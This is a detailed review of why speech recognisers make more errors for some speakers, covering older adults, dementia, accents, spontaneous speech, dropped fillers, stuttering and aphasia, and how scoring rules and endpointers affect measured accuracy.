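Speech recognition does not appear to be substantially less accurate for healthy older adults who speak English in a quiet room. The comparison of 192 younger and older adults found slightly fewer errors for the older group, and WildASR's error rates for English are so low that any disadvantage in reading aloud is unlikely to be large. This evidence covers many people in their sixties and seventies, but no good comparison exists for those over 85. The rise in errors in WildElder makes lower accuracy at that age plausible, and a study with a few dozen speakers in each age band could test this.

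The evidence that speech recognition is less accurate for older people is stronger for those with marked regional accents. Errors rose steeply with accent among the Chinese speakers over 75, and in the Dutch study older southerners had twice the error rate of southern teenagers. Accent is a more likely cause than age in both cases, but older people as a group can still be at a disadvantage if more of them than younger people have kept the accent of the place where they grew up.

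There is also good evidence that speech recognition is less accurate for people with dementia. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) found more errors for people with dementia than for other older adults reading the same commands. Age did not predict errors after they accounted for cognitive status. The evidence is less clear for mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Cohn and colleagues found no difference between people with MCI and healthy older adults, but *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data* reports less accurate transcripts for a combined group of patients with Alzheimer's disease or MCI.

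## Why ageing voices and unrehearsed speech are harder to recognise

Recognisers do well with many healthy older people but much worse with those who have dementia or a strong regional accent, and any explanation of the errors has to account for this difference.

### What the training data contain

Researchers often blame these errors on the training data. Tay and colleagues write that the usual collections come mostly from working-age adults with fairly standard accents. Another common claim is that most of the speech is read aloud. Both claims are true of the best-known public collections.

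LibriSpeech, which researchers have used for about a decade to train and test English recognisers, holds about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, according to OpenSLR, the site that distributes it. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) is nearly four times as large in English. Almost 100,000 people recorded it by reading out single sentences, most of them from Wikipedia. Speakers who gave their age account for 64% of the recordings, and few of them are old:

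| Age | Speakers | Share of recordings with a stated age | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 3,237 | 9.1% | 221 |
| 20–39 | 16,841 | 60.2% | 1,459 |
| 40–59 | 4,215 | 22.6% | 547 |
| 60–69 | 910 | 6.9% | 167 |
| 70–79 | 365 | 1.1% | 26 |
| 80 and over | 66 | 0.2% | 4 |

The hours are estimates based on the average recording length of 5.3 seconds. The shortage is worse in some other languages. In the Pashto part of Common Voice, speakers aged 60 and over made less than 0.1% of the recordings, according to *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026).

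Recordings of spontaneous speech are also scarce. Mozilla's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026) has only 18 hours in English, about 0.5% of the size of the read collection. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *CASPER* that most existing collections contain scripted dialogue. They recorded more than 100 hours of natural conversation to help fill the gap.

The usual claim fits Whisper less well. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set built from internet audio that already had transcripts, covering many environments, recording setups, speakers and languages. That suggests far more variety than a set of audiobooks, but the description doesn't show how much of the audio is conversation or how much comes from people over 70. Even if people over 70 supplied only 0.1% of Whisper's 680,000 hours, that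 would be 680 hours, more than twenty times as much as they supplied to English Common Voice.

Training only on read speech causes errors on other kinds of speech. Radford and colleagues found that recognisers trained on LibriSpeech match or beat a human transcriber on LibriSpeech recordings, but make roughly twice as many errors as a human on other collections. Patel and colleagues report that a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech had a WER of 2.4% on audiobooks and 34.3% on Casual Conversations, a collection with speakers of varied age, gender and skin tone. Another recogniser, trained on up to two million hours of more diverse speech, had a WER of 7.2% on Casual Conversations. The study behind these figures found no effect of age, so most of the extra errors probably came from something other than older voices, such as the change from audiobooks to casual talk.

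Patel and colleagues' experiment in Dutch also suggests that a shortage of older voices isn't the whole problem. They further trained the small version of Whisper on about 430 hours of lectures, news and conversation from Dutch adults aged 18 to 65. On read speech, the WER fell from 34.1% to 28.2% for people aged 65 and over, and from 25.5% to 22.4% for teenagers. The older group gained more, although almost none of the new training data came from people their age, so part of their original disadvantage must have come from Whisper's limited training in Dutch. The remaining gap of 5.8 points may reflect missing older voices or differences in accent or clarity, but the experiment didn't separate these causes.

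### How voices change with age

*Ageing Voices* (Vipperla, Renals and Frankel, 2010) describes the physical causes of presbyphonia, the medical term for the ageing of the voice. The lungs lose elasticity and the breathing muscles weaken, so less air passes through the throat. The cartilage in the larynx stiffens and the vocal folds vibrate less evenly. The tongue loses strength, the mouth gets drier and teeth fall out, all of which can blur articulation. Listeners may notice a quieter, breathier or hoarser voice, sometimes with a tremor, and slower speech with longer pauses.

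Each change could make a voice less like those in a recogniser's training data. A quiet voice is closer in loudness to the background noise, and turning up the volume amplifies both. Breathiness adds a hiss that can mask the differences between similar sounds. A tremor makes pitch and loudness waver during vowels that most younger speakers hold steady. Slow articulation spreads each sound over more audio frames than usual, and a weaker tongue can make different consonants sound similar.

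Vipperla and colleagues tested some of these explanations on recordings from the US Supreme Court. The court had used the same recording setup for years and everyone spoke formally, so differences in equipment and speaking style would not distort the comparison. They trained a recogniser on 90 hours of these hearings, then tested it on 27 speakers aged 30 to 45 and 12 aged 60 to 85. The WER was 10 points higher for the older speakers. Their words were, if anything, slightly easier for the language model to predict, so the cause was probably the sound of their speech. A lack of spontaneous training data cannot explain the difference either, because the recogniser was trained on the same kind of courtroom speech.

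The researchers then took recordings of eight younger speakers and altered one property of the voice at a time. Lowering the pitch by 10%, about the difference between the younger and older men, raised the WER from 32.1% to 33.2%. Adding jitter, an irregularity in the timing of vocal fold vibrations, made the voices very hoarse but raised the WER only to 32.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding shimmer, an irregularity in the loudness of the vibrations, also made no significant difference. This may be because a 25-millisecond frame covers about three vibrations of an older man's voice, so small irregularities partly average out.

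Articulation is the more likely cause. The older speakers' errors were concentrated in nasal sounds, vowels made with the tongue at middle height, and consonants that need a narrow gap at the tip of the tongue. Hoarseness doesn't explain that pattern well, but a weaker or less precise tongue could. The evidence is old and limited, though, because it comes from a type of recogniser that developers have largely replaced, and only two of the 12 older speakers were women. The age gap in this test was larger for women, while *Automatic Speech Recognition for ageing voices* (Vipperla, 2011) found a larger loss of accuracy for men across three collections of recordings.

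Voices also age at very different rates, and Vipperla and colleagues point out that smoking, illness and occupation all matter. In *Changes in Fundamental Frequency and F1 Across Chronological Age*, Parkman measured pitch and F1, a property of vowels, in 17 English speakers aged 22 to 79 and found that age had only a very weak effect on either. Even among the young men in Wormald and Harrington's study, no single feature of speech consistently predicted a person's error count. Age is therefore a poor predictor of how well a recogniser will transcribe someone, which may be why the average difference in error rates between age groups is often small.

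### Long pauses

Pauses create a different problem, because a voice assistant has to detect when the speaker has finished. Cohn and colleagues note that many voice interfaces accept a reply only within a set window and so interrupt slow speakers. Suppose a device stops recording after a second of silence. A woman says "remind me to take my tablets", pauses for two seconds to think of the time, and adds "at seven". The recording ends at "tablets", so even a perfect recogniser would miss the last two words. They look like words the recogniser deleted, although the software's timing caused the error.

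Recognisers can also transcribe words that nobody spoke when a recording is cut off. Tay and colleagues warn that these systems, which mostly learn from complete sentences, may fill in a likely ending when speech stops partway through a word or phrase.

Noise during a pause may add to recognition errors. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five gaps filled with artificial noise into recordings and ran them through seven recognisers. Each gap lasted only 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, well within the length of an ordinary hesitation. The average WER rose from 4.1% to 6.7% on English read speech and from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation, but by only about 10 points on Chinese conversation. The test shows that some recognisers handle interrupted conversation very badly, but natural pauses in a quiet room may cause far fewer errors than gaps filled with artificial noise.

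### What unrehearsed speech adds

The evidence that spontaneous speech causes errors is stronger than the evidence about age. The table shows average error rates for the same seven recognisers on two sets of recordings, before Tay and colleagues altered any of them. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean figures are character error rates.

| Language | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1% | 19.9% |
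| Chinese | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Japanese | 5.1% | 19.7% |
| Korean | 5.9% | 19.5% |

Different people made the two sets of recordings with different equipment, so speaking style may not account for all of the difference. But the difference is in the same direction in all four languages. Language Log's *Read vs. spontaneous speech* (2023) also reports large differences in sound and vocabulary between the two styles, even when the same speaker addresses the same audience.

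*Reconsidering Read and Spontaneous Speech* (2023), a review of training data, explains several of these differences. People pronounce words more fully when they read. In conversation they shorten or drop sounds, so "probably" may come out as "probly", and they sometimes leave out short words entirely. They also compose sentences as they speak, so a sentence may break off, change direction or repeat itself, which makes the next word harder to predict from patterns in edited text.

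Reference transcripts are also less reliable for spontaneous speech. When someone reads aloud, the text they read can serve as the reference, but spontaneous speech has to be transcribed afterwards, and the review puts transcribers' error rate at 5% to 10%. In one Austrian recording about a "Reflow-Ofen", a kind of oven used in electronics, the transcriber wrote "offen", the German for "open". A recogniser trained on such mistakes can learn to repeat them. If they appear in the test transcripts, a correctly recognised word can be counted as an error, so the measured difference between read and spontaneous speech probably includes some transcribers' mistakes.

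The review also argues that training on more untranscribed audio should help less with spontaneous speech than with read speech. When someone reads aloud, the text determines the sound, so patterns in the sound carry information about the text. The transcript of spontaneous speech depends on how a transcriber interprets the sound, which more audio doesn't reveal. As evidence, the review cites recognisers that learned from huge amounts of untranscribed audio and still did better on read speech. The same gap would appear if spontaneous speech were simply harder to recognise, so the argument remains mostly theoretical.

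People and speech recognisers have trouble with many of the same words. Wepner, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *What the Filler?*, gave 54 people and nine recognisers 46 hesitant utterances from Austrian conversations to transcribe. The average word error rate was 9.2% for the people and 19.3% for the recognisers. Both made more errors on very short words and on unusual pronunciations. Among words with at least one correctly transcribed neighbour, people and recognisers together got 3.3% wrong when the speaker had completed a sentence before hesitating, and 5.0% when the speaker hesitated mid-sentence.

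Filled pauses did not measurably worsen recognition of the words around them. When Wepner and colleagues replaced the "um" or "uh" in each utterance with background noise, the error rate stayed about the same. A speaker who often says "um" but otherwise speaks in clear, complete sentences may therefore get a fairly accurate transcript of everything else, though someone who keeps abandoning sentences probably won't. *When does it harm to be incomplete* also reports that recognisers did better on words when the disfluent words before them were removed. This fits how a decoder works, since an abandoned phrase makes it assign a higher probability to words that never come.

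Conversation also contains many short turns, which give a recogniser little context. *Context is all you need?* (Linke, Winkler and Schuppler, 2025) describes such turns as especially prone to error in transformers, the kind of neural network used in Whisper and many other current recognisers.

Adults have listened to conversation all their lives, and they still mishear reduced words and broken sentences. Training recognisers on more conversational recordings could bring them closer to human accuracy, but some of the difficulty is in the speech itself.

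Older people's choice of words could also make their speech harder to recognise. *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR* (2026) cites evidence that vocabulary and the way people organise stories shift with age, though these are group tendencies rather than one fixed style. Vipperla and colleagues cite studies in which older people used more words than younger adults when talking to a computer and addressed it as if it were a person. A recogniser designed for short commands would be less accurate on such requests, even when the speaker's voice is clear.

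### Age and dementia in the same study

Cohn and colleagues come closest to separating age from illness, because everyone in their study was an older adult and read the same words. They used the small and medium versions of Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on", and analysed 29 commands.

| Group | People | Average age | Average WER |
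|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 30 | 70.9 | about 12% |
| MCI | 28 | 72.2 | about 14% |
| Dementia | 25 | 77.8 | 32% |

The people with dementia were also about seven years older than the cognitively normal group, so these averages mix the effects of age and illness. To separate them, Cohn and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It also included gender, race, education, experience with voice assistants and type of command. Dementia raised the WER by 14 percentage points, while neither MCI nor age made a detectable difference.

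The study's estimate of the effect of age is imprecise. The margin of error allows anything from a 2-point fall in WER to a rise of nearly 5 points for each extra decade. The study also had no younger participants, so it can't show whether a healthy 75-year-old is harder to recognise than a 35-year-old. In a second regression, which replaced the diagnosis with measurements of the voice, age did predict errors, most likely because dementia was more common among the oldest participants. A study that records people's ages but not their health could easily mistake the effect of dementia for an effect of age.

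The task may explain why the MCI group showed no difference. Reading a short command takes little planning or memory, and Cohn and colleagues expect larger differences in spontaneous speech. They also assigned people to the MCI and cognitively normal groups by MoCA score rather than clinical diagnosis, so some people may have been in the wrong group.

The effect of dementia depended heavily on the type of command. The regression implies a gap of about 25 points on commands that control a device, such as "Alexa, volume 8", but only about 5 points on reminders. Cohn and colleagues don't explain the difference. Device commands are often very short, so the recogniser has less context and each mistake raises the WER more. One wrong word in a three-word command gives a WER of 33%.

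The gap also depended on the size of the recogniser. The coefficients imply that it was about 22 points with the small model and 6 points with the medium one. Cohn and colleagues chose these versions partly because they run on a laptop, which keeps health recordings private. A clinic that uses a small model for the same reason could disadvantage its patients with dementia much more than a clinic that uses a larger one.

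### Which features of the voice predicted errors

Cohn and colleagues measured eight features of each recording. WER was higher in recordings with quieter speech, more shimmer and a lower pause ratio (the share of the recording that is silent). All three were also typical of the participants with dementia. But a typical difference between recordings in any one of these features changed the WER by only 1 or 2 points, so these features explain only a small part of the disadvantage.

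The paper's statistical results consistently link fewer pauses to more errors, which is surprising because dementia usually brings more pauses. One sentence in its discussion mistakenly states the reverse. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people with dementia may have left too little silence between "Alexa" and the rest of the command.

Slow articulation could also explain it. Speech rate counts syllables per second of recording, and articulation rate counts them per second of actual talking. The two are related through the pause ratio:

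speech rate = articulation rate × (1 − pause ratio)

The regression included speech rate but left out articulation rate, because the two were too closely correlated. With speech rate held constant, a lower pause ratio means slower articulation. For instance, a person who averages 3 syllables per second articulates at 5 syllables per second if they are silent 40% of the time, but at only 4 if they are silent 25% of the time. The apparent effect of pauses may therefore be an effect of slow articulation, which was strongly associated with dementia in this study. That would fit the Supreme Court results, which also suggested an effect of articulation.

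The two studies examined shimmer in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Vipperla and colleagues added shimmer to otherwise healthy voices and saw no significant effect. In Cohn and colleagues' recordings, shimmer occurred naturally, alongside whatever else had changed in the speaker's voice. Shimmer may therefore indicate that a voice is hard to recognise without causing the difficulty.

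### Accent, hearing and the room

Other factors besides dementia become more common with age or vary between generations. Accent is one, and the steep rise in errors with accent among the Chinese speakers over 75 suggests that it can matter more than age. Cohn and colleagues' regressions do not include accent.

Hearing loss might lead people to speak too quietly or less clearly, or to miss part of a question. None of these studies separates the effect of hearing loss from that of age, so how much it contributes to recognition errors is unknown.

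Poor recording conditions can have similar effects to an ageing voice. Cohn and colleagues' participants spoke to Alexa over a video call, so a poor microphone could have made someone's voice seem weak. Tay and colleagues provide much clearer evidence because they altered only the sound quality of existing recordings, leaving the voices and words unchanged. On English read speech, a simulated distance of 4 to 16 metres from the microphone raised the average WER from 4.1% to 15.8%, a larger difference than the 10-point age gap in the Supreme Court recordings. Landline sound quality raised the WER on read speech to 10.4% but made almost no difference to conversation. Echo raised the WER on conversation from 19.9% to 31.9%.

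## Which hesitations disappear from transcripts, and why

Many hesitations are missing from automatic transcripts because of how the recogniser was trained. Its network detects the "um", but training has made it more likely to write the next word instead. These omissions differ from errors that occur when unclear articulation, a strong accent or a distant microphone makes a word hard to identify.

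### Fluent and disfluent words

In 2023, Romana and colleagues ran several recognisers on Switchboard, a widely used collection of telephone conversations, and calculated separate error rates for fluent and disfluent words. For words that belonged to any of their five kinds of disfluency,

disfluent WER = (deleted disfluent words + substituted disfluent words) / all disfluent words

The formula has no term for insertions because recognisers rarely add a hesitation that the speaker didn't make. The table shows five of the nine systems. WavLM is an open recogniser trained on audiobooks.

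| Recogniser | Fluent words | Disfluent words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (small) | 5% | 71% | 19% |
| WavLM | 13% | 57% | 33% |
| Microsoft Azure | 4% | 25% | 11% |
| Whisper (small), fine-tuned | 3% | 16% | 8% |
| WavLM, fine-tuned | 4% | 16% | 8% |

WavLM did badly on telephone calls in general. Whisper did well on fluent words but had the highest word error rate of all nine systems on disfluent words. This pattern looks more like a style of transcription than poor recognition.

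Fine-tuning on verbatim transcripts of other Switchboard calls cut Whisper's disfluent WER from 71% to 16%. Telephone sound quality can't have been the main obstacle, because the fluent WER fell only from 5% to 3%, though adapting to it could account for some of the improvement.

### Fillers that the network detects but does not write

*UMAI* (Kim, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside a current recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, which was among the six most accurate systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026. On recorded meetings from the AMI collection, Qwen3-ASR wrote only 201 of 3,067 filled pauses, or 6.6%.

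Kim took 600 utterances from the same collection and forced the decoder to follow the verbatim transcript word by word. At each of the 559 places where someone said "um" or "uh", Kim recorded how the decoder ranked the possible next tokens. The filler usually came second or third, and was in the top five at 77% of the places. The top-ranked token was usually the word after the filler. If a speaker says "the um budget", for instance, the decoder ranks "budget" first and "um" second. Because the decoder writes only the top-ranked token, the transcript omits the "um".

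Kim also worked out which word each of the decoder's 28 layers favoured. At layer 17, the filler ranked above the next word in 81% of cases. That fell to 19% by layer 23 and was 29% at the last layer. The decoder has evidence for the filler midway through the calculation, but the later layers override it.

A high ranking might mean only that "um" is plausible almost anywhere in conversation. To test whether the recogniser holds information about fillers that were actually spoken, Kim built a detector that uses the recogniser's internal states to insert missing fillers. The detector raised the share of spoken fillers that appeared in the transcript from 6.6% to 74.0%, and about 93% of the fillers in the resulting transcript were real. A detector that responded only to plausibility would have put many fillers in the wrong places. However, Kim trained the detector on labelled examples, so some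 of its success may come from that training rather than from information already in the recogniser.

The 2026 paper by Wagner and colleagues supports the same conclusion for Whisper. They froze all 764 million of its existing parameters and trained only 27 new tokens, some of which control whether the decoder writes a verbatim or a clean transcript. They scored the output with F1, which combines the share of disfluencies found with the share of marked disfluencies that are real. F1 rose from 12% to 53% in English and from 10% to 79% in German, although the training examples were all in English. Training 27 tokens could hardly have taught the network to detect new sounds, so it must already have had most of the ability.

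*Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) uses a dataset about hesitancy in which only 7% of the Whisper transcripts contain any filler word. Whisper also gives start and end times for each chunk of text, so a dropped "um" can leave a gap between chunks. However, silence would leave the same gap as a long "um".

### Training on cleaned transcripts

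Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to reproduce transcripts from the internet with little standardisation. They didn't measure how many of those transcripts omit fillers, but captions and published interviews often do, because text without fillers is easier to read. A network trained on such transcripts learns to omit them too.

Radford and colleagues found another case of Whisper copying a convention from its training transcripts. Early versions tended to add the speaker's name, and it was almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts named the speakers, so the model had learned to produce names that it could not infer from the audio. Briefly training it further on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

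Fillers can vanish even if many training transcripts keep them. Suppose 30% of the transcripts keep "um" and 70% skip to the next word. A network that has learned these proportions will give "um" a probability of about 0.3 and the next word about 0.7. If the decoder always writes the most probable token, it will never write "um". Real recognisers are less extreme, since the topic or the earlier text can indicate which convention applies. But this effect would explain why Kim so often found the filler ranked second or third.

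Wagner and colleagues trained copies of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts. With 10% verbatim transcripts, the F1 for disfluencies was 2%. When the verbatim share was between about 15% and 85%, the recogniser sometimes transcribed disfluencies and sometimes left them out, and the user could not control which.

The ordinary version of Whisper is inconsistent too. Wagner and colleagues had it produce ten alternative transcripts of each recording and compared the two that differed most. The typical difference was 15.1% of the characters on meeting clips with disfluencies and zero on clean audiobooks. Transcripts of two people who hesitate equally often could therefore contain different numbers of hesitations.

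Leaving hesitations out of the training transcripts may also make recognition slightly worse. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems*, fine-tuned a newer version of Whisper on recordings of people learning English. The WER was 6.2% when they removed the hesitations from the training transcripts and 5.5% when they spelled out each filler as it sounded. The lower WER doesn't prove that the model recognized the other words better, because part of the gain may come from transcribing the fillers correctly.

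### Scoring rules that hide the loss

Radford and colleagues delete "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um" from both the reference and the output before calculating WER on English. They developed their clean-up rules by looking for cases where harmless differences in style raised Whisper's WER. They warn that this risks fitting the scoring to the way Whisper transcribes.

The Open ASR Leaderboard follows these rules closely. According to Srivastav and colleagues, four of its eight English test sets have reference transcripts that keep at least some disfluencies. These sets cover meetings, earnings calls, TED talks, and a mix of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. The leaderboard removes the fillers from these transcripts too.

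The rules exempt only some of the missing words. For example, a speaker might say "I put the um the the keys in the uh drawer" and the recogniser might return "I put the keys in the drawer".

| Reference transcript | Words | Deletions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Verbatim, after Whisper's clean-up rules | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Intended speech | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The two fillers are not counted, but the two extra uses of "the" still count as deletions. Broken-off words also count, and so would "er" and "erm", the usual British spellings, because they are not among the six. Whisper's rules for other languages have no list of fillers, so omitting "äh" from a German transcript counts as an error if the reference includes it, although omitting "uh" from an English one does not.

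Such choices can change which system looks best, as they did in Toyin and colleagues' tests. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's service when they cleaned the transcripts lightly, but less accurate when they also removed fragments and repeated words and phrases.

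An error rate that ignores fillers doesn't reward a recogniser for dropping them, but it gives developers little reason to keep them. *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of German interviews, leaves fillers and broken-off words out of its main error rate because only verbatim recognisers produce them. This makes the comparison fairer to ordinary recognisers, but someone choosing a recogniser for a clinic would need the verbatim error rate, which *InterView-C* also calculates.

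*AgenticASR* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 917 utterances that rewards deletion. A good transcript on this test omits empty fillers and repetitions and keeps only the final version of anything the speaker corrected. The utterances include dictated memos, navigation requests and voice searches, for which most users would want a transcript like this. A recogniser tuned for this test would be a poor choice for measuring how someone speaks.

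### Broken words and repetitions

Learned omission explains missing fillers better than other missing disfluencies. Kim tried to recover broken-off words and repetitions from Qwen3-ASR in the same way and failed. When a speaker broke off partway through a word, the decoder had already chosen a complete word, such as "probably" or "paper", at the first token, so the transcript contains a whole word that the speaker never finished. The decoder showed more evidence of repetitions. The sound raised the repeated word from 13th to second in the ranking, but the next word ranked first from layer 22 onwards. Of about 24,000 places where a repetition might have been missing, only 511 had one missing, and the detector could reliably identify almost none of them.

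Recognisers trained to write verbatim transcripts have the same difficulty. One of these is CrisperWhisper, which Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) fine-tuned from Whisper to keep hesitations. When Wormald and Harrington used it for their thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, it correctly transcribed 93% of filled pauses, 73% to 78% of interrupted or repeated phrases, and only 30% to 56% of interrupted or repeated words and parts of words.

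Wormald and Harrington made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output. Several analysts checked the transcripts over several rounds, but they could still have overlooked hesitations that CrisperWhisper had left out, so the 93% may be somewhat too high. The large difference between fillers and broken words is harder to explain by such oversights.

The number of disfluencies in a man's speech did not predict the number of errors in his transcript. Each man produced between 31 and 111 disfluencies in five minutes of speech. The man with 111, whom the study calls Adeep, had a roughly average number of errors, and most of his disfluencies were filled pauses. Matthew had the second-highest total, mostly broken or repeated words, and his transcript had more than five times as many errors as Adeep's. A third man, Halim, produced about as many broken words as Matthew but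 was not among the three speakers with high error rates. Matthew also spoke fast and articulated loosely, and Wormald and Harrington attribute his 32% WER to the combination.

The German interviews in *InterView-C* suggest that a verbatim recogniser's success with fillers may not carry over to other languages or settings. CrisperWhisper drafted those transcripts too, and human annotators then had to add about four in five of the 1,432 filled pauses. Some of the omissions may have occurred because the annotators counted "mhm" as a filled pause, while CrisperWhisper's developers gave special tokens only to "uh" and "um".

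### How many fillers current systems keep

Most of the commercial services that Mei and colleagues tested in October 2023 removed fillers by default. Amazon's kept them, along with broken-off words. Most services kept repeated words, though Whisper sometimes dropped them. Newer measurements show much larger differences between systems.

*Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) measured how many fillers five speech recognition systems kept in their transcripts of people practising conversational English. The speakers came from India, Indonesia and Latin America, with about 2,000 utterances from each region.

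| System | India | Indonesia | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 0.4% | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Whisper | 1.6% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 5.3% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | 25.4% | 32.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 82.5% |

The two Omni systems are audio-language models, which are large language models that accept sound as well as text. Husain and colleagues think the larger one keeps more fillers because of its size. The wording of the instructions could also matter, since these models can follow a request for a verbatim transcript. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, another audio-language model, produced the reference transcripts, so Qwen3-Omni's figures will be too high if the two models tend to transcribe and omit the same fillers. However, human checks of 250 utterances per region agreed well with Gemini's transcripts.

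Wagner and colleagues tested several systems on English and German recordings. In the English recordings, one person reads conversation transcripts aloud, including the hesitations. The German recordings are 202 utterances with deliberate disfluencies. The first three columns of figures are F1 scores. The last column is the share of broken-off words for which the recogniser wrote any text in the right place.

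| System | Fillers, English | Fillers, German | Repetitions, English | Broken-off words, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (medium) | 14.3% | 13.7% | 7.6% | 29.6% |
| NVIDIA Canary | 24.2% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 33.7% |
| CrisperWhisper | 81.7% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | 92.5% | 22.3% | 84.8% | 71.0% |
| Reverb | 93.3% | – | 86.5% | 83.3% |

Reverb transcribes only English. AssemblyAI's service appears in both tables with very different results. Its F1 of 92.5% means it kept at least 86% of the English fillers, but in Husain and colleagues' test it kept between 18% and 32%.

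Acted hesitations are probably part of the explanation. Qwen3-ASR kept 22.9% of the fillers in recordings of the same reader, more than three times the share it kept in real meetings. The learners' accents and the settings may also have mattered, because some services let the customer choose how much to clean the text. A high score on one set of English recordings is a poor guide to how many fillers a system will keep for another group of speakers. A developer who needs the hesitations has to test the system on recordings of the people the tool will assess.

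### When missing hesitations look like worse recognition

A recogniser that drops hesitations will have a higher verbatim WER for people who hesitate more, even if it recognises everyone's other words equally well. Let p be the share of a speaker's words that are disfluent. With the error rates that Romana and colleagues found for off-the-shelf Whisper, the speaker's overall WER is roughly

WER = 0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.71 × p = 0.05 + 0.66p

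A speaker with 10% disfluent words would have a WER of 11.6%, and one with 30% would have a WER of 24.8%, even though the recogniser gets 5% of the fluent words wrong for both. The next table gives the same calculation for the other versions.

| Recogniser | 10% disfluent words | 30% disfluent words | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (small) | 11.6% | 24.8% | 13.2 |
| Microsoft Azure | 6.1% | 10.3% | 4.2 |
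| Whisper (small), fine-tuned | 4.3% | 6.9% | 2.6 |

The formula is an approximation. Applied to Whisper's overall WER of 19%, it gives about 21% of the words in the test as disfluent, but applied to Azure's 11% on the same recordings, it gives about 33%. Part of this mismatch may arise because the overall rates include some insertions that the separate rates leave out. The formula also treats all disfluent words alike, though a recogniser may handle fillers and broken words very differently.

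When Whisper is scored against verbatim transcripts, the 13-point gap could be mistaken for evidence that it recognises one group's speech less well. Intended-speech transcripts leave out hesitations, so scoring against them would not show that any were lost. Reporting separate error rates for fluent and disfluent words would avoid both problems.

Filler deletion doesn't account for every gap. Mei and colleagues removed fillers, fragments and repetitions from both texts and still found a WER 6 to 10 points higher for people with aphasia than for a comparison group. The average WER for speakers with aphasia varied by no more than 2 points depending on how thoroughly they cleaned the transcripts, far less than the example above might suggest. After the same cleaning, elderly speakers also had a higher WER than young ones in a regression that controlled for aphasia, background noise and the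 share of silence. This is evidence of an age gap that missing hesitations can't explain, although it comes from 2023 services and from interviews in which many speakers had aphasia.

How much filler deletion adds to an age gap depends on how much more often older people hesitate, and for healthy people the difference seems to be small. Bortfeld, Leon and colleagues (2001), in *Disfluency Rates in Conversation*, compared young, middle-aged and older adults who worked through a task in pairs, and found only slightly more disfluencies among the older ones. People were also more disfluent when describing abstract shapes than photographs of children, and when giving directions than when following them. By the formula for off-the-shelf Whisper, one extra disfluent word per hundred adds about two thirds of a point to the WER, so ageing alone should produce only a small gap through filler deletion.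 The effect is likely to be larger for language learners, who produced fillers at more than twice the rate of native speakers in research cited by Husain and colleagues.

Dementia adds silent pauses, which don't affect WER, and can also change which fillers people use. *Disfluencies and Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Yuan, Bian and colleagues, 2020) found that people with Alzheimer's disease used "um" much less often relative to "uh". A recogniser that drops both fillers or writes every filler as "um" removes that difference from the transcript. A person who falls silent where others would say "um" may have fewer deleted words than a healthy speaker, despite hesitating for longer.

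## Recognition errors for people who stutter or have aphasia

For people who stutter or have aphasia, disfluency is a lasting condition, and it often includes long silences and stretched or repeated sounds.

Stuttering affects about 1% of people. Its typical patterns are sound repetitions ("p-p-pop"), prolongations ("mmmmmom") and blocks, in which the speaker tries to say a word and can't get it out. Stuttering involves a loss of control over speech, unlike ordinary hesitation.

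A block can sound like a pause for thought. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) distinguished the two by listening for strain in the voice. Both researchers stutter, and they corrected the labels on a quarter of the clips they took from an existing collection. Blocks can also sound like prolongations. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), a set of guidelines designed with people who stutter, separates them by airflow, which is continuous in a prolongation and comes in bursts during a block. An ordinary verbatim transcript doesn't show blocks or prolongations because they don't add words.

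Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Some people with aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and search a long time for words, while others speak fluently but use wrong words or sounds. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues analysed American interviews and found that 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia had little or no audible speech, compared with 15% for a control group.

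### Voice assistants that stop listening

In 2022, Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter, 51 of them under 40. Of the 59 who had used a voice assistant, 36 said they would use it more if it didn't cut them off, and 34 said it didn't understand them well enough.

A voice assistant uses an endpointer to decide when to stop listening. The endpointer estimates how likely it is that the speaker has finished, and ends the recording when the estimate passes a threshold. Lea and colleagues at Apple tested the company's endpointer on recordings of people who stutter. At its usual threshold, the endpointer cuts off about 3% of requests from the general public. For 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off 23.8% of requests on average, and for seven of them it cut off more than half. The rate was higher for people who blocked more often.

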